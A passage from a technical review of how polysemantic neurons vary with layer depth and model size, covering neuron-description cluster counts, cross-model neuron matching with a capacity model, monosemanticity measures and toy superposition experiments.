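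A low average in layer 11 could mean that its neurons have more meanings, or that their meanings are harder to describe. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count the meanings. They had GPT-4o write broad descriptions of the text that activates a neuron most strongly, then split these into statements that each give one condition for the neuron to fire. Another model turned the statements into vectors, and an algorithm grouped similar vectors into clusters. Each cluster counts as one meaning. The table shows the average number of meanings per neuron, with the relative depth of each layer in brackets.

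| Model | Earliest layer | Second layer | Third layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.05 (16%) | 5.53 (32%) | 4.70 (65%) | 4.48 (100%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 (20%) | 2.49 (36%) | 2.22 (72%) | 2.32 (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 (14%) | 2.37 (26%) | 2.26 (51%) | 2.42 (71%) |

In Llama, the count is highest in layer 10, close to where Choi and colleagues found the lowest scores. The two results support each other, although both studies took examples from the same two collections of text and used similar simulators. Liu and colleagues' counts for Llama fall after layer 10, although they write that neurons become more polysemantic in deeper layers.

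The other two models show hardly any trend. The largest difference between layers is 0.27 clusters in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen. The researchers give no margins of error, but if individual neurons typically differed from the average by 1.5 clusters, each average would have a standard error of about 0.1, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers used the same layer numbers for both models, but Qwen has ten more layers, so the counts leave out its last quarter.

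The number of clusters can differ from the number of unrelated features. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama fires for the names of American towns with universities, such as Corvallis and Auburn. Liu and colleagues list three meanings for it: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns in general. These descriptions overlap, and the neuron may well have only one feature. The method can also miss a feature if GPT-4o mentioned it only once, because a cluster needs at least two statements.

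The counts also cover only the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer, which in Llama is 1.4% of the layer. Neurons that fire often may respond to more features, or to broader ones, than the average neuron. If the difference between these neurons and the rest varies with depth, the trend across layers could be different if all neurons were counted.

Llama has about twice as many clusters per neuron as the two smaller models, but this is weak evidence that polysemanticity rises with size. Qwen is larger than Gemma and has slightly fewer clusters. The three models also come from different developers, who trained them on different data. If the difference reflects the neurons themselves, a simple shortage of neurons doesn't explain it, because Llama's layers are about one and a half times as wide as the other two models'.

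Fewer clusters don't always mean better descriptions. Llama's last layer has the fewest clusters of the four, but its descriptions score only 0.41, compared with 0.51 in layer 5 and 0.52 in layer 20. Liu and colleagues scored each cluster's description separately, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron has many meanings. Neurons near the output may depend more on which word should come next than on the text so far. For example, Geva and colleagues checked whether the word that each neuron's output weights promote most matched the word that followed the neuron's top example. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10, but after that the match rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, far above chance.

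### Word detectors and unused neurons in early layers

A polysemantic neuron can have top examples that are easy to describe, so the high scores in the first layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama need not conflict with the evidence from probes, which found the most mixing in early layers. For the Pythia neuron that fires for "prime factors", for example, an explanation that mentioned only German words starting with "Schönhe" could predict most of the top examples and still leave out the neuron's other meanings.

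Voita and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of OPT by considering every activation instead of only the strongest ones. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. They counted a neuron as a token detector only if a few tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. Meeting this threshold is much better evidence of a single meaning than a good description of the top examples, although a rare second meaning could still make up the remaining 5%.

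All the neurons that never fired in the sample, called dead neurons, are in the first half of the network. The layers with the most dead neurons are also those where the other neurons fire least often, as one would expect if many of them have narrow functions.

Most token detectors reduce the signal for the token they detect, perhaps because the current token is no longer useful once the model starts predicting the next one. In models with at least 13 billion parameters, many detectors appear in the first layer. Detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover over 10,000, or about a fifth of the vocabulary. Extra layers can thus give more features their own neurons, even if no single layer has enough neurons for all of them.

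Explanation scores can fall with model size even as the number of token detectors rises, because token detectors are such a small share of all neurons that the average neuron could still become harder to explain. Factors other than size also affect how many narrow neurons a model has. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to a much wider range of tokens than those of both smaller and larger OPT models. Voita and colleagues attribute this to where the model applies LayerNorm, which rescales a vector of activations. It does so after each attention and MLP layer, while the other models do so before. If such a small change can matter more than size within one family, the difference between Llama and the smaller Gemma and Qwen models could also have causes other than size.

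## Matching neurons across models of increasing size

Larger models seem to contain more neurons with a single meaning than smaller ones, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons, and the rest appear at least as polysemantic as those in smaller models. The main evidence comes from neurons that recur in independently trained models. Researchers can find these neurons without a list of features, which probes require, or a description of what makes each neuron fire. Two networks trained separately are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in one neuron, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another network is more likely to have a single meaning.

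*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) found such neurons in image models with different architectures and training tasks, including classifiers and image generators. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) then counted these "Rosetta neurons" in language and vision models of increasing size.

### How the matching works

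The researchers run the same inputs through two models and record every MLP neuron's activation at every position. They then calculate the correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. The correlations below are invented:

| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 | Neuron B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neuron A1** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
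| **Neuron A2** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Neuron A3** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A1 and B1 match because 0.9 is the highest value in both its row and its column. A3 and B2 match for the same reason. Their correlation is only 0.5, but the rule sets no minimum. A2 has no match, despite its correlation of 0.7 with B1, because B1 correlates more strongly with A1. The rule also leaves out near-duplicates, so if one model has two clean neurons for French and the other has one, only one of the two can match.

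For language models, Dravid and colleagues used about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. Because models split text into tokens differently, they divided the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each model's activations within each segment. For vision models, they paired an image generator with a model that analyses images, and used 50,000 generated pictures. Using generated pictures instead of real ones probably made little difference. When they matched two image-analysis models, generated pictures produced about 93% as many matches as real ones, and the two sets overlapped by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

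Some matches will arise by chance, because the highest correlation in any table always counts as a match. The researchers ran two tests to gauge this effect. First, they matched untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size, so a larger pool of candidates doesn't produce the trend by itself. Second, they matched trained models but shuffled the positions in one of them, so that each activation was compared with an activation for unrelated text or a different part of a picture. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again without a steady rise, which shows that real matches depend on neurons responding to the same inputs.

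### More matches but a smaller share

The language comparisons paired models of similar size from different families:

| Families | Smallest pair | Largest pair | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OPT | 160M and 125M | 12B and 13B | 6 |
| OPT and Qwen2.5 | 1.3B and 1.5B | 30B and 32B | 5 |
| Pythia and GPT-2 | 160M and 124M | 1.4B and 1.5B | 3 |

The vision models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and came from three families. OpenCLIP learns from captioned pictures, DINOv2 from unlabelled pictures, and Pixio by filling in missing parts of pictures.

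In every comparison, the number of matched neurons, *R*, followed a power law, *R* = *cN*^α, where *N* is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is less than 1, matched neurons make up a smaller share of the total as models grow. At α = 0.6, increasing *N* tenfold multiplies the number of matched neurons by 10^0.6, or about four, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was.

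| Exponent | Matched neurons after a tenfold increase in neurons | Matched share, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this fiftyfold increase gives about ten times as many matched neurons, while their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its original value.

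The fits were very close, with *R*² around 0.99, but some of the curves have only three points, which many steadily rising curves would fit well. So the evidence that the share shrinks is stronger than the evidence for an exact power law. The share also shrank when the researchers counted only neurons that matched across three families, and when they relaxed the matching rule to require only that neurons be among each other's several closest. This last result makes it less likely that near-duplicates explain the trend.

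An unmatched neuron may still respond to only one feature, which the other model spreads over several neurons or doesn't represent at all. Or it may never fire, like many neurons in OPT models, and so can't match anything. OPT is in two of the three pairs of language model families, so inactive neurons may have affected those two curves, but they can't explain the similar result for Pythia and GPT-2.

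The share of neurons that match across models depends heavily on the matching threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five independently trained GPT-2 Small models. They counted a neuron as matched if its best correlation with a neuron in another model exceeded its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons by at least 0.5. Three quarters of the way through training, about 5.7% of neurons met this threshold. The share was 11.3% with a margin of 0.4 and 2.4% with a margin of 0.6.

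Nandan and colleagues also report that setting these few neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. This is surprising, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. If this is right, the unmatched neurons contribute very little in GPT-2 Small, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they store most of the model's features in superposition.

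### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share with a mathematical model in which a limited number of neurons represent many features. They rank the features by how much each helps the network's predictions, and assume that the importance *w* of the feature with rank *r* is proportional to *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

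Each feature also has an isolation score *s*, which is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else, measured in the neuron where the feature stands out most. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. A score near 0 means the feature has no neuron of its own.

More isolation makes a feature easier to read from its neuron, but with diminishing returns. If the feature and the interference both follow normal distributions, the benefit is proportional to log(1 + *s*), so raising *s* from 0 to 1 helps as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The total amount of isolation is limited. Networks usually keep the average variance per neuron roughly constant, and the mathematical model includes a minimum level of noise in every neuron, so the scores can add up to at most κ*N*, where κ is a constant. The best allocation then solves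 the following problem:

maximise Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would help. For the feature with rank *r*, a small increase is worth *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), so this ratio must be constant. Let *r*₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. The constant is then the importance of that feature, and

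*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for ranks up to *r*₀, and 0 for all others

When *r*₀ is large, these scores add up to approximately *r*₀^β/(β − 1). This total must equal κ*N*, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed isolation score grows at the same rate. If neurons match when their feature's score exceeds a fixed threshold, the number of matches follows a power law in *N* with exponent 1/β, which is less than 1 because β is greater than 1.

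For example, take β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of 3. With about 10,000 neurons, *r*₀ is about 100, and with about 40,000 it is about 200:

| Rank of feature | Isolation with 10,000 neurons | Isolation with 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The larger network has four times as many neurons but only twice as many features at or above the threshold (100 instead of 50), so the share of neurons that match a feature halves. The neurons that already matched also become cleaner. The feature with rank 50 accounts for 75% of its neuron's variance in the smaller network and 94% in the larger one.

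Unmatched neurons show the opposite trend. The isolation scores of all features below the threshold add up to about 50 in the smaller network and 100 in the larger one, but the number of unmatched neurons quadruples, so the total score per unmatched neuron halves. Dravid and colleagues call this growing separation between clean matched neurons and mixed unmatched ones the Neuron Polarization Effect.

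Clean neurons should match across models better than mixed ones because the interfering features differ between models. If a feature has isolation *s* in both models, and each model mixes in different other features, the correlation between the two neurons is *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.94 for a score of 15. A match does not prove that a neuron has a single meaning, because both models could mix the same unrelated features, for example as a result of their training data.

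The calculation assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. If the number of features stopped growing, a large enough network could have a separate neuron for every feature, and the remaining neurons would be spare rather than polysemantic. The researchers didn't measure β independently. An exponent of 0.6 implies that β is about 1.67, but any exponent between 0 and 1 would correspond to some value of β. The power law is therefore weak support for the explanation, and the prediction about polarization is a better test.

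They also simulated pairs of networks with up to about 131,000 neurons and recovered the predicted exponents. But they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons, so the simulation shows that matching can find isolated features, not that training isolates them in this way.

### Testing the predicted polarization

In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of each neuron's output weights, which is high when the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens in the vocabulary. In Pythia, the average for matched neurons rose with model size, while the average for unmatched neurons fell and stayed near zero. The gap between the two averages also widened with model size in OPT and Qwen2.5.

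Some of the rise for matched neurons could come from the way it was measured. The researchers compared each neuron's output weights with each token's vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated directions are closer to perpendicular in a wider model, so the same similarity stands out more. If a neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with ten tokens out of 50,000 and pointed in a random direction relative to the rest, its excess kurtosis would be about 0.4 with vectors of length 512, as in Pythia 70M, and about 23 with vectors of length 4,096, as in Pythia 6.9B. Real token vectors aren't random, so the effect may be smaller.

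This problem doesn't affect comparisons between matched and unmatched neurons within one model. It also makes the unmatched neurons' low scores more informative, because even a weak preference for a few tokens should be easier to detect in a wider model. But low kurtosis doesn't show that a neuron is mixed, because some neurons with one clear function also score low.

Vision models have no vocabulary, so the researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to classify neurons. They gave it the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, with maps of where in each picture the neuron fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. Textures and abstract concepts counted as features, as did objects. For each OpenCLIP model, GPT-5.4 classified five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones. The share classified as monosemantic rose with model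 size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

This is the most direct evidence that the unmatched neurons become more mixed, but it depends on the judge. To check the judge, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron. Five were the pictures that activated the neuron most strongly after its top 20, and five came from the weaker half of all pictures. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed 30% of the activating pictures, and 87% of the pictures it chose were correct.

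The check shows that GPT-5.4 can recognise what a neuron responds to, but not that it can count the neuron's features. Like the people in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, it could correctly predict the responses of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. The check also covered only the smallest OpenCLIP model. If unmatched neurons in larger models respond to subtler features, GPT-5.4 might wrongly call them polysemantic.

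GPT-5.4 labeled fewer neurons monosemantic when it was shown more pictures, up to 50, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained. The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than the exact share of monosemantic neurons.

### Narrower features in larger models

The capacity model also predicts that some matched neurons in larger models will respond to rarer features, because features further down the ranking cross the threshold. To test this, Dravid and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that activated each matched neuron most strongly. In larger models, these passages came more often from code and mathematics, relative to how common such text is in the sample, and less often from general prose and conversation. Random unmatched neurons showed no comparable shift. All Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more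 code.

One matched neuron, about halfway through Pythia 6.9B, responds to JavaScript. The researchers used its average activation to select functions from a collection of code in six programming languages, stopping when they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript section contains. The selection was almost entirely JavaScript, with an F1 of 0.98. Using an unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose strongest examples in The Pile also involved JavaScript, gave an F1 of only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. The functions selected with this neuron were often in PHP, another language common on websites.

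The researchers had chosen both neurons using different text from the test, so the result isn't due to picking whichever neuron did best on it. But the collection contained only code, so it would not have revealed a second, unrelated meaning in ordinary prose. The experiment also involved just one neuron of each kind, so it shows how selective a matched neuron can be but gives little evidence of how selective they usually are.

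### Depth and exceptions

Matched neurons don't have a consistent position in the network. Dravid and colleagues divided each model into 12 sections from input to output and found matches in many of them. In Pythia 6.9B and one of the OpenCLIP models, the matches were concentrated in early layers, but in other sizes they were distributed differently.

The matches in early layers fit poorly with a simple rule that early layers of language models contain only mixed neurons, but they could be single-word detectors like those Voita and colleagues found. The depth profile only counts the matches in each layer, so it doesn't show whether matched neurons are less mixed in some layers than in others.

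DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception to the trend, because its number of matched neurons doesn't rise steadily with model size. Its training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of its internal activations close to their values from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features line up with neurons. If so, the number of matched neurons depends on training as well as model size.

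The largest language models in the study have about 30 billion parameters, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. All are base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Extending the power law to the largest current models requires assuming that it holds well beyond the tested range.

### The claim that clean neurons decline

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) propose in *Learning from Emergence* that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons and that this is a key reason why they perform better. They compare a small network to a pupil who memorises answers and a large one to an adult who understands the method. Part of their evidence is that removing a neuron that responds to French harms a large model less than a small one. This could also happen if large models have more neurons that contribute to processing French.

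Their measure of monosemanticity doesn't require labelled features. For an activation *z* of a neuron, it is

φ = (*z* − average)² / variance

The score is high when an activation is far from the neuron's usual value, on the assumption that a monosemantic neuron fires rarely and strongly. But the score doesn't measure how many features can activate the neuron. If a neuron's activation is 1 on a share *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is (1 − *p*)/*p*. A monosemantic neuron for a feature present in 20% of inputs therefore scores 4, while a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each present in 1% of inputs and never together, scores 49.

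Wang and colleagues then trained networks to have fewer high-scoring neurons. Their method replaces an unusually high activation with the neuron's average, so that later layers learn not to depend on it. It also reverses the training signal to the neuron, because the ordinary signal would push its activation even higher. Applying the method to one neuron per batch raised the average score of the language model BERT on a set of language tests from 79.6 to 80.2. Three sizes of an image model improved by at most 0.2 percentage points.

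These gains are small, and it is unclear whether fewer monosemantic neurons caused them. In a check on one of the image models, a training step lowered φ by an average of 0.013% with the method and 0.003% without it. Making a network rely less on single neurons could also help it for other reasons. Even if inhibiting monosemantic neurons improves performance, that wouldn't show that they become rarer as models grow.

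Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tested the trend with size more directly, using 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three sets of text, each with nine labels, such as nine human languages or nine programming languages. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average φ and compared the scores for that label with the scores for all text. A larger difference suggests that the neuron is more specific to that label.

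The difference, measured with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, shrank as the models grew. The average φ for the best label also fell. It was lowest in the middle layers, which the researchers therefore consider the most polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found the most context neurons in those same layers, but they searched for the best neurons, whereas randomly chosen neurons show what is typical.

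Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the labels, which is a serious limitation. A neuron that detects only "prime factors" is monosemantic, but it would distinguish poorly between French and German. Feature splitting could also produce the decline, since the narrower neurons of a larger model would fit broad labels such as "JavaScript" less well. The results for programming languages were also irregular, with unusual values for the smallest model.

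They also trained three Pythia models for a tenth of the usual number of steps, with a penalty on the highest values of φ in two middle layers. Accuracy on three question-answering tests mostly rose, by a relative average of about 2%. But on one of these tests, which has mostly four-option questions, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On an easier version of that test, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. The training experiments are therefore weak evidence that monosemantic neurons hold models back.

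Yan, Xiang and colleagues dispute the decline in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024). They used the measure based on large input weights and negative biases and found no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size. Pythia 410M appeared more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, but Pythia 1B appeared less so than Pythia 1.4B. Among GPT-2 models, the two largest appeared more monosemantic than the medium one. This measure is a poor guide to whether neurons are polysemantic, so the absence of a trend doesn't settle the question.

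Yan and colleagues also found that training GPT-2 models to prefer some answers over others made their early layers appear more monosemantic. If this holds for better measures, the trends in base models may differ in the assistants built from them.

### Whether both trends can be true

A growing number of clean neurons is compatible with a decline in the typical neuron. The figures below are invented, except that the matched share falls as it would with an exponent of 0.6:

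| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Matched neurons | 20% | 8% |
| Clean among matched neurons | 60% | 80% |
| Clean among unmatched neurons | 20% | 15% |
| Clean among all neurons | 28% | 20% |
| Number of clean neurons | 28,000 | 202,000 |

The larger model has seven times as many clean neurons, but a smaller share of its neurons are clean. That share would have fallen even if the unmatched neurons hadn't changed. If 20% of them were still clean, the overall share would fall from 28% to 25%, only because matched neurons make up less of the total.

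A random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about 200 matched neurons in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, so a study like Wang and colleagues' could find a decline. A search of the same two models for the best neuron for each feature could find an improvement. Gurnee and colleagues found such an improvement for facts about people and programming languages. Like a random sample, OpenAI's explanation scores describe the average neuron, and they fall with model size.

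Whether a study finds a change with size can also depend on whether it reports the mean isolation per neuron or the fraction of clean neurons. In the capacity model, total isolation is proportional to the number of neurons, so the mean stays the same as the network grows. But a small minority of neurons accounts for more of the total, and the fraction of neurons above any given level of isolation falls.

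However, nobody has shown that this is why the studies differ. Wang and colleagues didn't separate matched from unmatched neurons, and the decline in scores they found could come from labels that fit larger models less well. Dravid and colleagues also studied Pythia models, so researchers could calculate the scores separately for matched and unmatched neurons. If the decline comes from the unmatched majority becoming more mixed, scores should fall mainly among those neurons. If scores also fell among matched neurons, which appear to become cleaner and narrower, the labels would be a more likely explanation.

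## Small networks trained at different widths

In small networks, adding neurons lets more features have a neuron of their own, but it doesn't guarantee that neurons will be monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one feature. The share of monosemantic neurons peaks at about one neuron per feature, and some networks with twice as many neurons as features remain mostly polysemantic. Researchers can establish this because they create the training data and so know every feature in advance. They can also change only the width, which no published family of language models allows.

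### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then restore it. Each number in the long list *x* is one feature. It is 0 with a probability that the researchers choose, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix *W* turns *x* into the shorter list *h*, and the same matrix, transposed, produces the reconstruction *x*′:

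*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The features differ in importance, which is the weight given to a feature's squared error in the loss. In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was present on every input, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. When features were rarer, it began to store some of the less important ones in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. When they were very rare, even the most important features shared dimensions.

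The final ReLU makes it useful for features to share a dimension, because it lets the network distinguish two features stored in opposite directions along that dimension unless both are present. Networks without the ReLU never shared dimensions, however rare the features were.

The researchers also trained networks on 400 equally important features with about 30 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so features per dimension stayed the same. When features far outnumber dimensions, the network therefore uses extra width to represent features it had left out, and sharing doesn't decrease. The same may have happened in Pythia, where compound words needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones.

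### Feature capacity

Capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. If *wᵢ* is the direction that represents feature *i*, its capacity is

*Cᵢ* = (*wᵢ* · *wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*)²

The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each of two features pointing in opposite directions has 1/2, each of three spaced evenly around a circle has 2/3, and each of five has 2/5. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality, and Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are identical.

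Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a network should divide a limited amount of capacity among features. In the best division, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a full dimension if capacity beyond that would still reduce the loss by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less. Dravid and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning in their capacity model for large networks.

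To get exact results, Scherlis and colleagues chose a simple task. The correct output is a weighted sum of the squared features, where the weight *v* is the feature's importance. The network has fewer neurons than there are features, and each neuron squares a mixture of them. The best capacity for a feature is then

*C* = ((*k* − 1)*v*/λ − 2) / (*k* − 3)

Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. The cutoff λ falls as the network gets wider, so that the capacities always add up to the number of neurons. The kurtosis *k* rises as features become rarer. It is 3 for a normal distribution, whereas excess kurtosis subtracts 3 to make that value 0.

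Features with an importance of at least λ get a full dimension, those with less than 2λ/(*k* − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. If a feature is present on a proportion *p* of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, *k* is 1.8/*p*. The most important feature that shares is therefore up to 8.5 times as important as the least important one that does if features are present on 10% of inputs, and up to about 90 times if they are present on 1%. For features present on at least 60% of inputs, *k* is 3 or less, so the formula no longer applies and the best solution involves no sharing.

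The formula also shows what happens as the network gets wider. Suppose there are ten features with importances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and each is present on 10% of inputs:

| Neurons | Capacity of feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 5 | Feature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

With two neurons, the network leaves out features 9 and 10. With four, it represents all ten features, but nine of them share dimensions. With eight, five features have a full dimension each and five share. Extra width can thus increase the number of features that share dimensions before reducing it.

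Capacity describes the directions of features rather than individual neurons. In this task, rotating all the features relative to the neurons would not change the output, so a feature with a capacity of 1 might still be spread over every neuron. Scherlis and colleagues found similar divisions of capacity in networks trained with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother activation function. But finding out whether a neuron is mixed requires looking at its weights or activations.

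### Rare features and mixed neurons

Elhage and colleagues did this with a network that has a ReLU on its hidden layer. It receives 100 features, which can be positive or negative, and has to output the absolute value of each. It can do so for one feature with two neurons, one that fires for positive values and one that fires for negative values. The network's 40 neurons are therefore enough for 20 features without any sharing. The researchers changed only how often features are present, and judged by eye from the weights how mixed the neurons were:

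| Inputs on which a feature is present | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 100% and 30% | All monosemantic |
| 10% | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A few highly polysemantic, for less important features |
| 1% and 0.3% | More polysemantic neurons, with more features each |
| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

A layer's neurons can therefore go from all monosemantic to all polysemantic without any change in width. This supports the idea that polysemanticity varies with depth because some layers represent rarer features than others, but it doesn't show which layers of a real network represent the rarer features.

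Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Top activating examples would not reveal this mixing, because nearly all of them would show the main feature.

In a smaller network that had to store ten features in five neurons, very rare features each corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for one pair per feature. This is a compact version of the scheme in which three Pythia neurons together identify "social security". Training did not easily produce this arrangement. For each level of rarity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss.

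### 512 features and a growing number of neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied network width directly. Their data had 512 features, each present on one in 64 inputs, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix mixed the 512 values into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the original values. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the researchers could change the number of neurons without affecting the input or the output. The narrowest networks had 16 neurons, and others had 1,024, twice the number of features.

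They measured how selective each neuron was by presenting each feature on its own and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. This threshold is strict, since a neuron with a response of 1 to one feature and 0.01 to another would fail. But the score includes every feature, unlike most measures for real networks.

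The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, while their share of all neurons peaked when there was one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest networks. When they made some features much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons in wide networks was still rising after the loss had levelled off, probably because the networks were still learning the rarest features.

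The share of clean neurons can fall beyond the peak without features becoming more mixed. If each of the 512 features has exactly one clean neuron, a network with 1,024 neurons is 50% clean. In one network of this size, 503 features had one clean neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Only about half of the neurons were clean, although nearly every feature had one, so a random sample of neurons would make this network look much worse than a search for the best ones.

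For features with two clean neurons, the second neuron improved accuracy somewhat. A weak signal for a feature is often interference from other features and is best ignored. With one ReLU neuron, the network's response to a feature is zero up to a certain strength, then rises linearly. With two, the response can rise steeply at first and then follow the true value more closely.

Some of the mixed neurons also had a clear function. In the cleanest networks with 1,024 neurons, Jermyn and colleagues found about 65 neurons that responded to many features. Together, these neurons raise every output slightly in proportion to the strength of the feature, which corrects for the clean neurons not responding to weak signals. Their number grew with the size of the input, from 33 for an input of 32 numbers to about 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. A shortage of neurons can't explain why they are so polysemantic,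 because the network has plenty of neurons for its features.

### The same loss with clean or mixed neurons

At the same width, the number of clean neurons still varied greatly with the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Networks with 1,024 neurons all reached the same loss, but those trained at low rates were mostly polysemantic. Many of their neurons responded to most of the 512 features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what these neurons do. At high rates, most features got a clean neuron. Having more neurons than features therefore made a clean solution possible but did not guarantee that training would find it.

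The clean neurons had negative biases and the mixed ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron silent until its input is strong enough, which prevents it from responding to interference. The researchers therefore started all neurons with a bias of around −1. At first no neuron fired, so training could not adjust them. The researchers let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and stopped the shrinking for the second half of training. The resulting networks had mostly one clean neuron per feature at every learning rate they tried. A penalty on large activations gave similar results.

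Compared with ordinary training, the negative start made no visible difference to the loss in networks with 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly in those with 256 to 512, and lowered it in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, and that clean neurons work better for this task once there are enough.

Unlike ordinary training, the negative start also made a large share of neurons clean when there were fewer neurons than features. The paper says this did not hurt performance, although its comparison shows slightly worse performance just below one neuron per feature. Two networks of the same width, trained on the same data, can therefore perform almost equally well even when one is much more polysemantic. A difference in polysemanticity between two real models of different sizes could likewise come from their training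 settings rather than their size.

These biases give another reason to doubt that large input weights and negative biases are enough to show that Pythia's early neurons are mixed. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, the neurons with negative biases are the clean ones. They need those biases to pick out one feature from an input that squeezes 512 features into 64 numbers.

When the network instead had to output absolute values, cleaner networks had a lower loss, but starting with negative biases didn't reliably produce them. It worked only if the learning rate was high or the biases shrank more slowly. The researchers think this task takes longer to learn, so the biases had already shrunk too far by the time the network could benefit from them.

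Common features also had a different effect than in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, where all 40 neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present on 30% of inputs. When Jermyn and colleagues made each feature present on about a quarter of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons were left, even with two neurons per feature. This is probably again because the input is compressed, since about 128 features are present at once and a network can't recover that many exactly from 64 numbers. Whether rare features lead to more mixing may therefore depend on how compressed a layer's input is. Layers may differ in this as well as in how rare their features are, which further complicates explanations of depth based on rarity.

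### Features that share a neuron by chance

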